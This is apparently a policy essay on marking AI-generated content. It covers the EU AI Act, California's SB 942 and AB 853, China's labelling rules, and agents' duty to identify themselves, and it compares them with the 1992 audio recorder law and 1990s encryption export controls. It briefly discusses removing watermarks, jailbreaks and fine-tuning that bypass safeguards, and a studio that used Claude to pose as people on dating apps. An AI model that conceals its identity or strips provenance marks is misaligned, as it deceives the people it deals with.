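The alternatives to watermarking also have weaknesses. Detectors that judge a text by its style can work on unmarked text, but Dathathri and colleagues note that they perform inconsistently and may misidentify non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated more often. A provider could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and search for matches, but this would raise the same privacy objections as other long-term logs. Watermarking needs no record of the conversation, and the green-list method's false-alarm rate can be calculated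 in advance. Dathathri and colleagues recommend combining several methods.

The argument from ordinary users is weaker for open-weight models, because people can remove the watermark by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions may erase most of the watermark without knowing it was there. Everyone who downloads the company's version then gets a largely unmarked model. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, as evidence that people often share edited versions. A watermark in the weights would still mark text from people who only quantise a model, which compresses it to fit their own computer, because quantisation barely weakens the watermark.

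## Marking laws in the European Union and California

Since 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required companies to mark content that their AI systems generate. A provider that runs its own model can comply by changing its server software. Models that other people run are harder to cover. Lawmakers have tried to reach them through companies that build products on them, websites that offer their weights for download, and camera makers.

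### Models and systems in the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must identify the output accurately, withstand alterations and work with other companies' tools, as far as current technology and reasonable costs allow.

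The duty applies to systems, which are products people can use, such as chatbots, but not to models on their own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that developers of free and open-source components, including models, have no duties under Article 50 if the components don't amount to a system. Article 50 still applies to open-source systems.

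Publishing GLM-5.3's weights therefore does not by itself give Z.ai a marking duty. If a Dutch company builds a writing app on GLM-5.3 and sells it under its own name, that company is the provider and must mark the text. It runs the software that picks the words, so it can add a watermark such as SynthID-Text. Z.ai would have the same duty for any chatbot it offered in Europe. But if a student runs the weights at home to write an essay, no company controls the software, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a user's duties.

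A free, open-source program that combines a model with a chat window is probably a system, so its publisher has to build in marking, but anyone who can edit the program can remove it. A business that removes the marking and offers the altered version under its own name becomes a provider with its own duty to mark, but a private user who removes it at home probably doesn't.

Providers also have to give people a way to check for the mark, because Article 50(2) requires it to be detectable. The Commission exempts corrected spelling, translations and source code, including comments, from marking, but AI-written summaries need a mark.

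### How the code of practice changed

The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to supply the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

According to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, to make compliance easier for companies that later build on the models. This would have gone further than the Act, because Article 50(2) doesn't bind model developers. The marks would also have had to survive fine-tuning and merging, which weaken such marks today.

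The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared on 10 June 2026 after a second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). It only encourages model developers to build in watermarking, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. A model developer may sign the code to show customers that its marks are good enough, but the company that offers the finished system remains responsible.

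Providers that sign must usually mark content with both a signed statement in the file's metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts need no mark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than this.

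Three provisions of the final code make it easier to apply to systems that don't run on a provider's servers. One excuses providers from securing the secret key they use to sign metadata where local deployment makes this impossible. A provider can keep the key to itself on a server, but if the key is in a program on someone's computer, the owner may be able to extract it and sign false statements, for instance that a genuine photograph came from the provider's image generator. A locked phone might protect a key in its hardware, but an ordinary computer running open-source software usually can't.

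The code normally requires providers' terms of use or documentation to prohibit the deliberate removal of metadata marks. An open-source licence lets people alter the software, so a prohibition could conflict with it. For systems and models under such licences, the code requires only a notice in the documentation that leaving marks in place is good practice. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that providers can't guarantee what happens downstream in either case.

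The third provision limits record-keeping. A provider may keep a log or digital fingerprints of its output to help recognise it later, but these can't replace the required marks. Users must have control over what the provider logs. The code also says it creates no general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts. A bank with a zero-retention contract can therefore receive marked text, and a phone can mark an image without sending the request to anyone.

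The code is stricter about detectors. They must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run. Detectors must be open to the general public if the public may see the content. But for watermarks in plain text, providers can restrict access to verified experts until detection becomes more reliable. These experts include media organisations, so a newspaper should be able to get access.

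### Start dates, fines and signatories

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act shortly before the marking duty began. According to the Commission's guidelines, the amendment gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply. That grace period has now expired, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* on the day it ended. Content generated before 2 August doesn't need a mark.

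A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50 means.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers. The list published by the European Commission (2026) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Hugging Face are not on it. They may still comply by other means, and Article 50(2) may not cover some of what they publish. But few developers of the strongest open-weight models have promised to follow even the voluntary parts of the code.

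The July regulation bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the systems are meant for this purpose or their providers haven't taken adequate precautions against it. According to an explanatory passage in the regulation, providers that keep control through a platform or web interface might have to follow up cases of misuse. If people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

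This avoids requiring a developer to repair copies it can't reach. It also means that the provider has the least to do after release for the models whose safeguards users can most easily remove, so the precautions it takes before release matter more. Those precautions must address foreseeable ways of bypassing the safeguards that don't require significant technical changes. A typed jailbreak would clearly qualify. Whether a short round of fine-tuning does may depend on how easy fine-tuning has become, since ready-made programs now automate much of it.

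### California's user count and 96-hour rule

California's law covers less content than the EU's. The *California AI Transparency Act* of 2024 (SB 942) requires marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text. The marks must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The provider must also offer a free tool that detects them.

These duties fall on a "covered provider", a person or company that produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. A company with a website or an app can count these people. A developer who publishes weights can count downloads, but can't tell how many people use each copy. For example, a small studio's website might have 40,000 monthly visitors while two million people use its image model on their own computers. To enforce the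 law against the studio, California would have to prove a user count that the studio itself doesn't know. A large company such as Meta would easily pass the threshold through its own services.

SB 942 also requires covered providers that license their systems to other companies to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep the system capable of marking its output. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. ComplianceHub.wiki expects the revocation duty to change how companies write their contracts.

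The provider of a hosted system can enforce the revocation itself by refusing the licensee's requests. In June, Anthropic cut off every user of two models within hours. But a provider has to notice the problem first. A licensee of a hosted image generator might remove the marks on its own servers after receiving the images, and the provider would see only normal requests.

Revoking a licence doesn't work well when the weights are published, for several reasons. The provider receives no requests, so it probably won't learn that someone has disabled the marking. It may not know who that person is, because an open licence usually grants the same rights to everyone who obtains a copy, including from a third party. Many open licences have no provision for withdrawing those rights from one user. Even if the provider could revoke the licence, the user's copy of the model would still work.

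Under SB 942, California's Attorney General or a local government lawyer can sue a licensee who keeps using a system after its license is revoked, seeking an injunction and legal costs. This could work against an established company, whose lawyers would tell it to stop, but it would do little about an anonymous person who shares a modified image generator under a false name.

### Download sites, platforms and cameras

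The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) amended SB 942 to cover more groups of companies. It also delayed the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, which LexBlog attributes to a wish to align with the EU's AI Act.

From 1 January 2027, a website or app that offers a generative AI system's source code or weights for download may not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. Unlike revocation, this rule doesn't depend on finding each user. A few large sites distribute most popular open models, so a site that removes an unmarked image generator makes it much harder for ordinary people to find.

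The drafting leaves unclear which systems the rule covers. The definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text, but SB 942 requires disclosures only in images, video and audio. Read literally, the rule might therefore force sites to remove every text model, including GLM-5.3, because none of them places those disclosures. A more sensible reading would cover only systems that must place disclosures under SB 942. But only covered providers have that duty, so sites could then keep offering an unmarked image generator from a developer with fewer than a million users.

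It is also unclear when a set of weights "places" a disclosure. Separate software often adds the mark after the model has produced an image. A site could offer the weights together with this software, but a user could quickly delete it. If offering both satisfies the rule, the rule guarantees only that images are marked by default. If sites must instead require marking that is built into the weights, they face the task that the EU's drafters made voluntary.

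The word "knowingly" protects sites that haven't tested every upload. It may also discourage them from testing, since a prosecutor would find it harder to prove that a site knew a model was unmarked if the site never checked. If a researcher reported an unmarked model to the site, the site would have to look into it or risk a penalty.

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation. For covered providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, each day counts as a separate violation, so a full year would cost about $1.8 million. The clause on daily violations doesn't mention download sites, so a site that offers one unmarked model all year might owe only $5,000, although a prosecutor could argue for more than one violation. Under the AI Act, a company with annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

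AB 853 also applies to large social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass-messaging platforms from January 2027. They must check files for standard provenance data, meaning information in or attached to a file about its origin, and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly remove this data where it is technically feasible to keep it. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks. This difference matters for metadata because a platform can delete it when compressing an upload, even if the provider attached it correctly.

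Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from January 2028 on must let users mark genuine recordings. The mark contains the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. Marking must be on by default, as far as this is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards.

Marking real recordings doesn't require cooperation from whoever runs an AI model. A newspaper could ask for the camera's mark on a photograph, and someone with a private image generator couldn't honestly supply one. But someone can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the file would carry a valid mark. An unmarked photograph may also be genuine, because the photographer might have used an older camera or switched the mark off to protect a source.

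| Point of control | Who has to act | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| AI system (EU and California, 2026) | The company that offers the system | Private copies and, in California, text and less popular systems |
| Download site (California, 2027) | Sites that offer weights or source code | Copies people already have, direct file sharing and sites beyond California's reach |
| Online platform (California, 2027) | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Content that never had a mark or lost it earlier, and smaller platforms |
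| Recording device (California, 2028) | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Older devices, marks switched off and photographs of screens |

These controls can support one another. A mark that an image generator adds is more useful if social networks display it, and the rule for download sites makes unmarked generators less convenient to obtain. None of these controls stops a person who already has a model's weights and wants to deceive someone, so they mostly affect people who keep the default settings.

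California's laws on AI content also face opposition in court and in Washington. The law firm Pillsbury describes a federal strategy to limit, challenge and potentially override state AI laws. It also reports that X, the social network, sued over AB 2655, a separate California law that requires large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content. X argued that the law violates the First Amendment. SB 942 may be easier to defend, because it requires companies to attach facts about a file's origin without requiring them to judge whether its content is deceptive. If a court struck down one part of AB 853, a severability clause would preserve the rest.

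### China's labelling rules

China introduced its own labelling rules on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, as well as hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for these hidden labels and warn users about content that is or appears to be AI-generated. App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling.

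The Chinese rules, like the European ones, mainly target companies that offer services, so a developer that only publishes weights has fewer obligations. The two sets of rules differ on record-keeping. A Chinese provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep a log for at least six months. The log makes the user easier to trace if the request goes through a company's service.

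### When an agent contacts someone else

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A person who opens a chatbot usually knows that a machine will answer, but someone who receives an e-mail from another person's agent may not realize that a machine sent it.

The Act never mentions agents. According to Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding rules on them through the July regulation but decided against it. Its guidelines instead require an agent to identify itself to the person who gave it a task and to anyone else it deals with, for instance when it makes a booking or negotiates a contract. The office assistant would therefore have to say that it is an AI when it e-mails the bakery and when it invites Priya to the false budget review.

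The Commission adds that an agent should disclose who it is acting for. This would help a baker who needs to know who will pay. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI, so a court might not accept the additional duty. Some users would also have good reasons to object, for example a tenant whose agent asks other landlords about vacant flats before the tenant has given notice.

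A provider often can't predict whom its agent will interact with. The same agent might sort files in the morning and write to suppliers in the afternoon. In such cases, the Commission wants providers to design the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Conventus Law, writing about an earlier draft, calls this a meaningful expansion of the duty. A provider could instruct the model to introduce itself, or have separate software add a line to every outgoing message. Using separate software is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model to follow the instruction.

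On a private copy, the user can delete both the instruction and the added line. Article 50(1) binds the provider and puts no separate duty on someone who only uses an agent. A business counts as a provider if it develops an agent and puts it into service under its own name. It is less clear whether a private person who assembles an agent from open weights also counts, and the person dealing with that agent could rarely find out who built it.

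Human involvement can also remove the duty. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. It is not enough that someone could step in. Under these rules, the studio that used Claude to play thousands of people on dating apps would have had to tell any European users that they were talking to an AI. This responsibility would have fallen on the studio because it offered the apps, while Anthropic only supplied the model.

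A California law that took effect in 2019 made it illegal to use a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law holds the user responsible regardless of who supplied the software, so such a rule can apply to someone who runs a private agent. But a prosecutor has to identify the user and prove intent to deceive, while the EU can examine a provider's product before anyone complains.

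The duty to mark content covers only part of what agents produce. A report that an agent writes for a person needs a mark, but its working notes, browser actions and messages to other software don't. The Commission also exempts source code and several kinds of structured data, including JSON configuration files. An e-mail to a bakery would usually be under 200 tokens. In much of an agent's everyday work, then, telling people directly is the only transparency that EU law requires.

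Chains of agents make even that harder. If the office assistant has a second agent phone the bakery, the guidelines still require the caller to identify itself as an AI and name the person it represents. The second agent has only the information the assistant passed on, so the assistant has to include that person's name with the cake order.

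## The 1992 law on digital audio recorders and the MP3 player

Lawmakers required hidden marks in digital content long before generative AI. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law, made manufacturers of digital music recorders include a system that limited copying by reading and writing such marks. The Act applied only to these recorders, and within a few years people were copying music on computers, which it did not cover.

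### The bargain over digital tape

In the mid-1980s, electronics companies introduced digital audio tape (DAT) recorders. Ordinary cassettes added hiss each time a copy was copied, but digital copies sounded almost the same as the original after any number of generations, so record companies feared that home copies would replace sales. The manufacturers feared lawsuits. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that people could tape television programmes at home to watch later, but the two industries disagreed about whether that ruling covered music.

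The first technical remedy, Copycode, failed. Developed by CBS Records, it removed a narrow band of sound from a recording so that a chip in the recorder could detect the gap and stop recording. According to a 1992 U.S. House committee report, government tests found that Copycode harmed the sound, sometimes failed to prevent copying and was easy to get round.

Record companies and manufacturers agreed on a replacement, the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), in Athens in July 1989. Songwriters and music publishers objected that they would receive no payment, and a year later they sued Sony. All the groups settled in June 1991, and Congress turned the settlement into law the following year. *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (Hull, 2002) describes the Act as a compromise that ended nearly twenty years of dispute.

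Under the settlement, manufacturers had to include SCMS or an equivalent and pay a royalty on recorders and blank media. In return, copyright owners could not sue manufacturers for selling the recorders or consumers for using them to copy music non-commercially.

### A flag against copies of copies

SCMS uses a flag, a short code that travels with the music but doesn't alter the sound. The flag records whether anyone claims copyright and whether the source is an original or a copy. Suppose someone wants to copy a CD onto digital tape:

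1. The CD player sends the recorder the music, with a code for a copyrighted original.
2. The recorder makes the copy and marks the new tape as a copy.
3. If someone plays that tape into another digital recorder, the second machine reads the mark and doesn't record.

The owner of the CD can still make a thousand tapes directly from it. SCMS only stops the people who receive those tapes from copying them digitally.

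The flag works only if the receiving machine is built to act on it, so the Act required manufacturers to include the system. They could owe up to $2,500 in damages for each recorder without it. The Act also banned devices and services whose main purpose was to bypass it.

### The royalty on one recorder

The rates are in the statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 101* reproduces. The first company to make or import a recorder and distribute it in the United States pays 2 per cent of the transfer price, which is roughly the manufacturer's price or the value declared at customs. For a recorder with a transfer price of $300:

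$300 × 0.02 = $6

The minimum royalty on a recorder is $1, and the original maximum was $8, or $12 for a unit containing more than one recorder. The maker of a $600 single recorder would therefore have paid $8, instead of the $12 due without the maximum. The rate for blank media is 3 per cent, so the royalty on a $5 tape is 15 cents.

The statute also sets how the money is divided. Before administrative costs, record companies receive about $2.30 of the $6, featured artists $1.54, music publishers $1, songwriters $1, and backing musicians and singers 16 cents. The manufacturer owes the same amount no matter how much the buyer copies.

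### How the definitions left out computers

Three definitions, each dependent on the next, determine which machines the Act covers:

- A **digital audio recording device** is a consumer machine whose digital recording function is "designed or marketed for the primary purpose of" making digital audio copied recordings.
- A **digital audio copied recording** is a digital reproduction of a digital musical recording, "made directly from another digital musical recording or indirectly from a transmission".
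- A **digital musical recording** is an object that contains "only sounds" and minor related material. It can't be an object "in which one or more computer programs are fixed", apart from instructions for playing the sounds.

A music CD meets the last definition. A hard drive that holds the same album and a word processor does not.

Computer makers had asked for this result. In a court brief, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2019) and six other groups explain that a computer with SCMS would have had to search all incoming data for the flag, which manufacturers expected to slow it down. Manufacturers also didn't want the Secretary of Commerce, who could approve alternatives to SCMS, to have a say in designing their products.

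An earlier draft of the Act used "phonorecord", an existing legal term for almost any object that stores sounds. Congress replaced it with the narrower "digital musical recording" after consulting the computer and telecommunications industries.

### The Rio in court

The Rio, a portable player from Diamond Multimedia, was about the size of an audio cassette and held roughly an hour of music. It played MP3 files, which were about a twelfth the size of uncompressed music files. Users loaded songs from a computer through a cable. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record companies, sued to stop sales of the Rio because the player lacked SCMS and Diamond had paid no royalty.

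In 1998 a trial judge decided that the Act covered the Rio but refused to ban it. According to Internet Library, a site that summarises court decisions, the judge reasoned that adding SCMS to the Rio would achieve nothing, because it copied files from computers, which didn't need to have the system.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals also refused to ban the Rio, but on the ground that the Act didn't cover it. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain considered the two ways a machine could make a digital audio copied recording.

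The first was to copy directly from a digital musical recording. The Rio copied only from a computer's hard drive, and hard drives normally hold programs and databases as well as music. The drive was therefore not a digital musical recording, so copying from it didn't count as copying directly from one.

The second was to copy from a transmission, such as a radio broadcast. The RIAA argued that the Rio did this indirectly, because someone could record a song from the radio, load it onto a computer and then move it to the Rio. O'Scannlain replied that "indirectly" described copying a recording by way of a broadcast. The RIAA's reading would have restricted second-hand copies of a broadcast while letting people record the broadcast itself freely. Since the Rio couldn't receive broadcasts, it failed this test too.

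The trial judge had worried that excluding hard drives would make the Act ineffective, because any recorder could avoid it by copying music from a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Computers were also exempt, because their primary purpose was not to record music.

SCMS would have made little difference to the Rio anyway. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and SCMS treats unmarked music as an original that people may copy. The Rio could not send its songs to a computer or another device, although users could move its memory card to another Rio. O'Scannlain concluded that the Rio without SCMS allowed less copying than SCMS would have permitted.

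### Music systems in cars

Later car systems raised a different question about the law's definitions because they copied CDs onto a hard drive in the car, whereas the Rio had copied from a hard drive. In 2014 the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, which had joined the case against the Rio, sued General Motors, Ford, the maker of Chrysler cars and three of their suppliers for omitting SCMS and paying no royalties.

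The CDs clearly qualified as digital musical recordings, so the dispute was about the copies. In *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc.* (2020), Judge Harry Edwards relied on the word "another" in the definition of a copied recording. He reasoned that if a machine copies from "another digital musical recording", its own copy must also be one. The drives in the cars held navigation software, maps and other programs, so they failed the "only sounds" test.

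The Alliance argued that the court should examine only the partition that stored the music. A partition is a section of a drive that software treats as a separate drive. These partitions arguably held only sounds and related material. Edwards called the idea interesting "metaphysically speaking" but rejected it. If a court could ignore everything outside the music partition, it could also ignore everything except the song in any object that contained one, and the "only sounds" test would exclude nothing. For a typical single-disk drive, the relevant object was the whole disk.

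A royalty could thus be due on a machine that only recorded music onto a music disc, but not on one that also gave directions and stored everything on one drive. Edwards acknowledged that technology had made the bargain less attractive to the music industry, but said the industry needed to persuade Congress. The court did not decide the claims about General Motors' flash-memory systems or whether the Rio fell outside the Act.

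### What took over

By the time the Rio case reached the appeal court, Congress had adopted another approach in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which restricts circumventing technical measures, such as encryption, that protect copyrighted works. A machine can read and copy a flagged file unless it is built to obey the flag, but it can't use an encrypted file without a key. The 1998 law generally doesn't require computer makers to respond to any particular protection measure, so they have no duty under it to obey a plain "do not copy" flag. According to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, this reflects the industry's continuing dislike of compulsory flags.

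Record companies also sued over file sharing. Napster, a service for exchanging MP3 files, repeatedly cited the Rio decision in its defence, but Salon's *Rio's Pyrrhic victory* (2000) reported that the argument had not succeeded. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the 1992 Act didn't cover downloads to computer hard drives, so Napster couldn't use the immunity that the Act gave to owners of covered recorders. The computer exemption removed the Act's protection as well as its duties, although ordinary copyright defences such as fair use still applied.

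Licensed services later gave people a legal alternative. Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003 and sold individual songs, and subscription streaming followed. These services pay for the music customers buy or play, while the 1992 royalty depended on sales of recorders and blank media. A streaming company can also cut off a customer by closing the account, while the maker of a tape recorder could not stop a buyer from using it.

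### Whether the law failed

The Act did little to protect against digital copying. DAT never became popular with consumers, and the machines that replaced it were exempt. David Nimmer, a copyright scholar quoted in the Association's brief, called the Act "the worst thing that had ever happened to the Copyright Act". He objected to its arbitrary technical detail and to Congress's haste in regulating a revolution that never happened.

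Still, the parties got much of what they had bargained for. Manufacturers could sell digital recorders without the threat of copyright suits, and musicians and publishers gained a right to royalties. Computer makers kept SCMS out of their products.

The evidence that Congress deliberately exempted computers is strong. Diamond supported its account of the negotiations with a participant's sworn statement, which a court might discount because Diamond stood to gain. But Edwards found the same intention in the change from "phonorecord" to "digital musical recording", and in congressional reports that said the Act would not cover ordinary computers. In *Alliance of Artists & Recording Cos. v. Gen. Motors Co.* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia likewise described computer-based recordings as "intentionally carved out".

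The record companies are less likely to have understood how much they were giving up. Before compression improved, a single CD filled hundreds of floppy disks and one song took hours to download. Exempting computers probably looked like a small concession to avoid a powerful opponent. Congress did plan for some change. The Act covers new recording formats and lets the Secretary of Commerce approve new copying controls. But Congress assumed people would keep copying music with machines built mainly for that purpose.

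The scheme might have failed even if the law had covered computers. The Association warns that searching for flags would have conflicted with the encryption that protects internet traffic, and that SCMS could have blocked lawful copies, including those of works out of copyright. It was arguing for the car makers and had reason to stress these problems. But a computer's owner can install new software, so someone would probably have written a program that ignored the flag.

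The Act and a rule requiring watermarks from a hosted chatbot both place a safeguard in a product from an identifiable company, and a user can avoid either safeguard by doing the same task on a private computer. California's definition of a covered provider leaves a similar gap for less popular systems. But a manufacturer had to choose a recorder's safeguard before selling the device, while a chatbot's provider can improve a watermark at any time. Music listeners also gave up very little by switching, because a computer copied songs about as well as a DAT recorder, whereas someone who leaves a hosted chatbot for a model that runs at home usually has to accept a weaker model.

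## Encryption controls bound to chips, disks and books

The Audio Home Recording Act applied to a tape recorder but not to a computer that did the same job. Similarly, US export rules in the 1990s let people send a printed copy of an encryption program abroad freely but required a licence to send the same program on a disk.

The program encrypted messages, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key could read them. US intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign communications, and officials feared that strong encryption would stop the agencies from reading them. The State Department therefore put encryption software on its list of munitions, along with tanks, body armour and radar. A separate scheme, the Clipper chip of 1993, offered people strong encryption in a device whose keys the government could obtain.

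### One program on paper and on disk

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. According to Karn's amended complaint, the book included printed source code for 14 encryption algorithms. The department replied on 2 March that its munitions rules did not cover the book. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classed it as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, and sued after the State Department (1995) confirmed its decision in June 1995.

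All the code on the disk was also printed in the book, but the disk was quicker to use. A computer can't run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions the machine carries out. Someone with the disk could start compiling almost at once, but a reader of the book first had to type or scan more than 100 pages and correct the mistakes.

Karn conceded that the book took more time and effort. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) ruled that this was a rational basis for treating the book and the disk differently. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code as speech. But he found that the government was restricting the code because of what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so the rule had to pass only a moderately strict test.

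Karn also argued that the rule was pointless because foreigners could already get the algorithms from servers abroad. Richey refused to examine this argument because, he said, the President decides foreign policy. He added that without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. By that reasoning, the rule could be useful even if it stopped only some copies.

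The extra effort did not stop determined people. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code as printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

### Bernstein's argument that code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that filled less than four printed pages. He wanted to publish it along with a paper and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper.

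Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. He thought this distinction was absurd and wanted to show how easily someone could build an encryption system around a hash function. He left the hash function out, so the published code couldn't encrypt anything until a reader added one.

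In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) compared cryptographers' use of source code to economists' use of graphs. The government argued that code can control a machine directly, but Fletcher did not accept that speech loses all protection because it has some practical function. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license talking.

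The licensing process also let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review the result. Fletcher held that the government could not make scientists submit to such a system before publishing.

The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, saw source code mainly as a tool for building encryption machines. He accepted that academics like Bernstein used it to discuss ideas, but thought most people just wanted to keep their messages secret. Fletcher's narrow ruling did not treat all software as expressive, and it left open whether object code was speech.

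### The rules of 1996 and 2000

While the cases were in court, the government changed the rules twice. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules kept Karn's distinction, exempting printed source code but not the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. The government also reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, which would have blocked the method the PGP volunteers used.

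In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave up most of this system. People could now publish encryption source code online without waiting for a licence, as long as they notified the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit had by then withdrawn its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The court dismissed the appeal in April 2000, after the rules had changed. The withdrawn ruling, the best-known decision on code as speech, is therefore not binding precedent, although other courts have often cited it.

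### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clipper chip was meant for telephones and similar devices. It relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key:

1. Each chip received a serial number and its own secret key, which the owner couldn't read.
2. The government divided a copy of the key into two parts and gave them to separate agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury.
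3. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also sent its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's own key.
4. Investigators with a court order recorded the call and used special equipment to read the serial number.
5. They certified their legal authority to both agencies, which released their parts of that chip's key.
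6. The investigators combined the parts, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

Neither agency could work out a key alone. The real keys had 80 binary digits, but suppose a chip's key had only four, and the two parts were 1011 and 0110. Writing a 1 wherever the parts differ and a 0 wherever they match gives the key, 1101. An agency that held only 1011 could not rule out any of the 16 possible keys.

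This protected users against one dishonest official, but they still had to trust the government as a whole. The keys were built into chips that people already owned, so if someone stole both sets, the government could not send out an update the way a provider can with a classifier.

Key escrow also worked only if people bought the chip, and the government did not ban other encryption. PGP had been free since 1991 and ran on an ordinary computer. A drug dealer who knew that investigators could unlock Clipper calls had good reason to use something else. A user could also encrypt a file with PGP before sending it through a device with an escrow chip, so that investigators who removed the chip's encryption would find the file still encrypted.

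The government hoped that its own purchases would make the Clipper chip cheap and common. AT&T built the chip into a telephone security device, but the Justice Department was the only large buyer. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze disclosed a flaw that could let people use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Fixing the flaw would not have given private customers a reason to prefer Clipper to a product without escrow.

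### Why the government gave way

People usually give four reasons why the United States relaxed its encryption export rules in 2000: encryption software had spread, American companies were losing sales, foreign products were available, and courts were starting to rule against the rules.

The courts probably mattered less than the fame of the Bernstein case suggests. *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (FindLaw, 1999) said the ruling would force a rethink of encryption policy if it stood, but called that a "huge 'if'". The ruling didn't stand, and Karn had lost his case. The Sixth Circuit also held that source code was protected speech, but only in April 2000, after the rules had changed. The threat of a final defeat in court may still have encouraged the government to change the rules itself.

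The content of the new rules is better evidence. Besides easing exports of source code, they made it much easier to export finished retail products with strong encryption. The speech cases gave the government little reason to ease retail exports, because Fletcher had left object code out of her ruling, but software companies had been asking for this for years. Online shops and banks needed encryption, and foreign customers who couldn't buy a strong American product could look for one elsewhere. In October 2000 the US government itself chose a Belgian design for its new encryption standard.

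The commercial explanation depends partly on the other two. Companies could lose sales to foreign rivals only because those rivals existed. As free software spread, intelligence agencies also gained less from the controls in return for those lost sales.

### What the delay achieved

The controls may have been fairly successful at keeping strong encryption out of the products most people used, though they look like a failure if their purpose was to keep it away from every foreigner. In the mid-1990s Netscape made a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and an export version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million values a second would try them all in about 13 days, but would need around 10²⁵ years for a 128-bit key.

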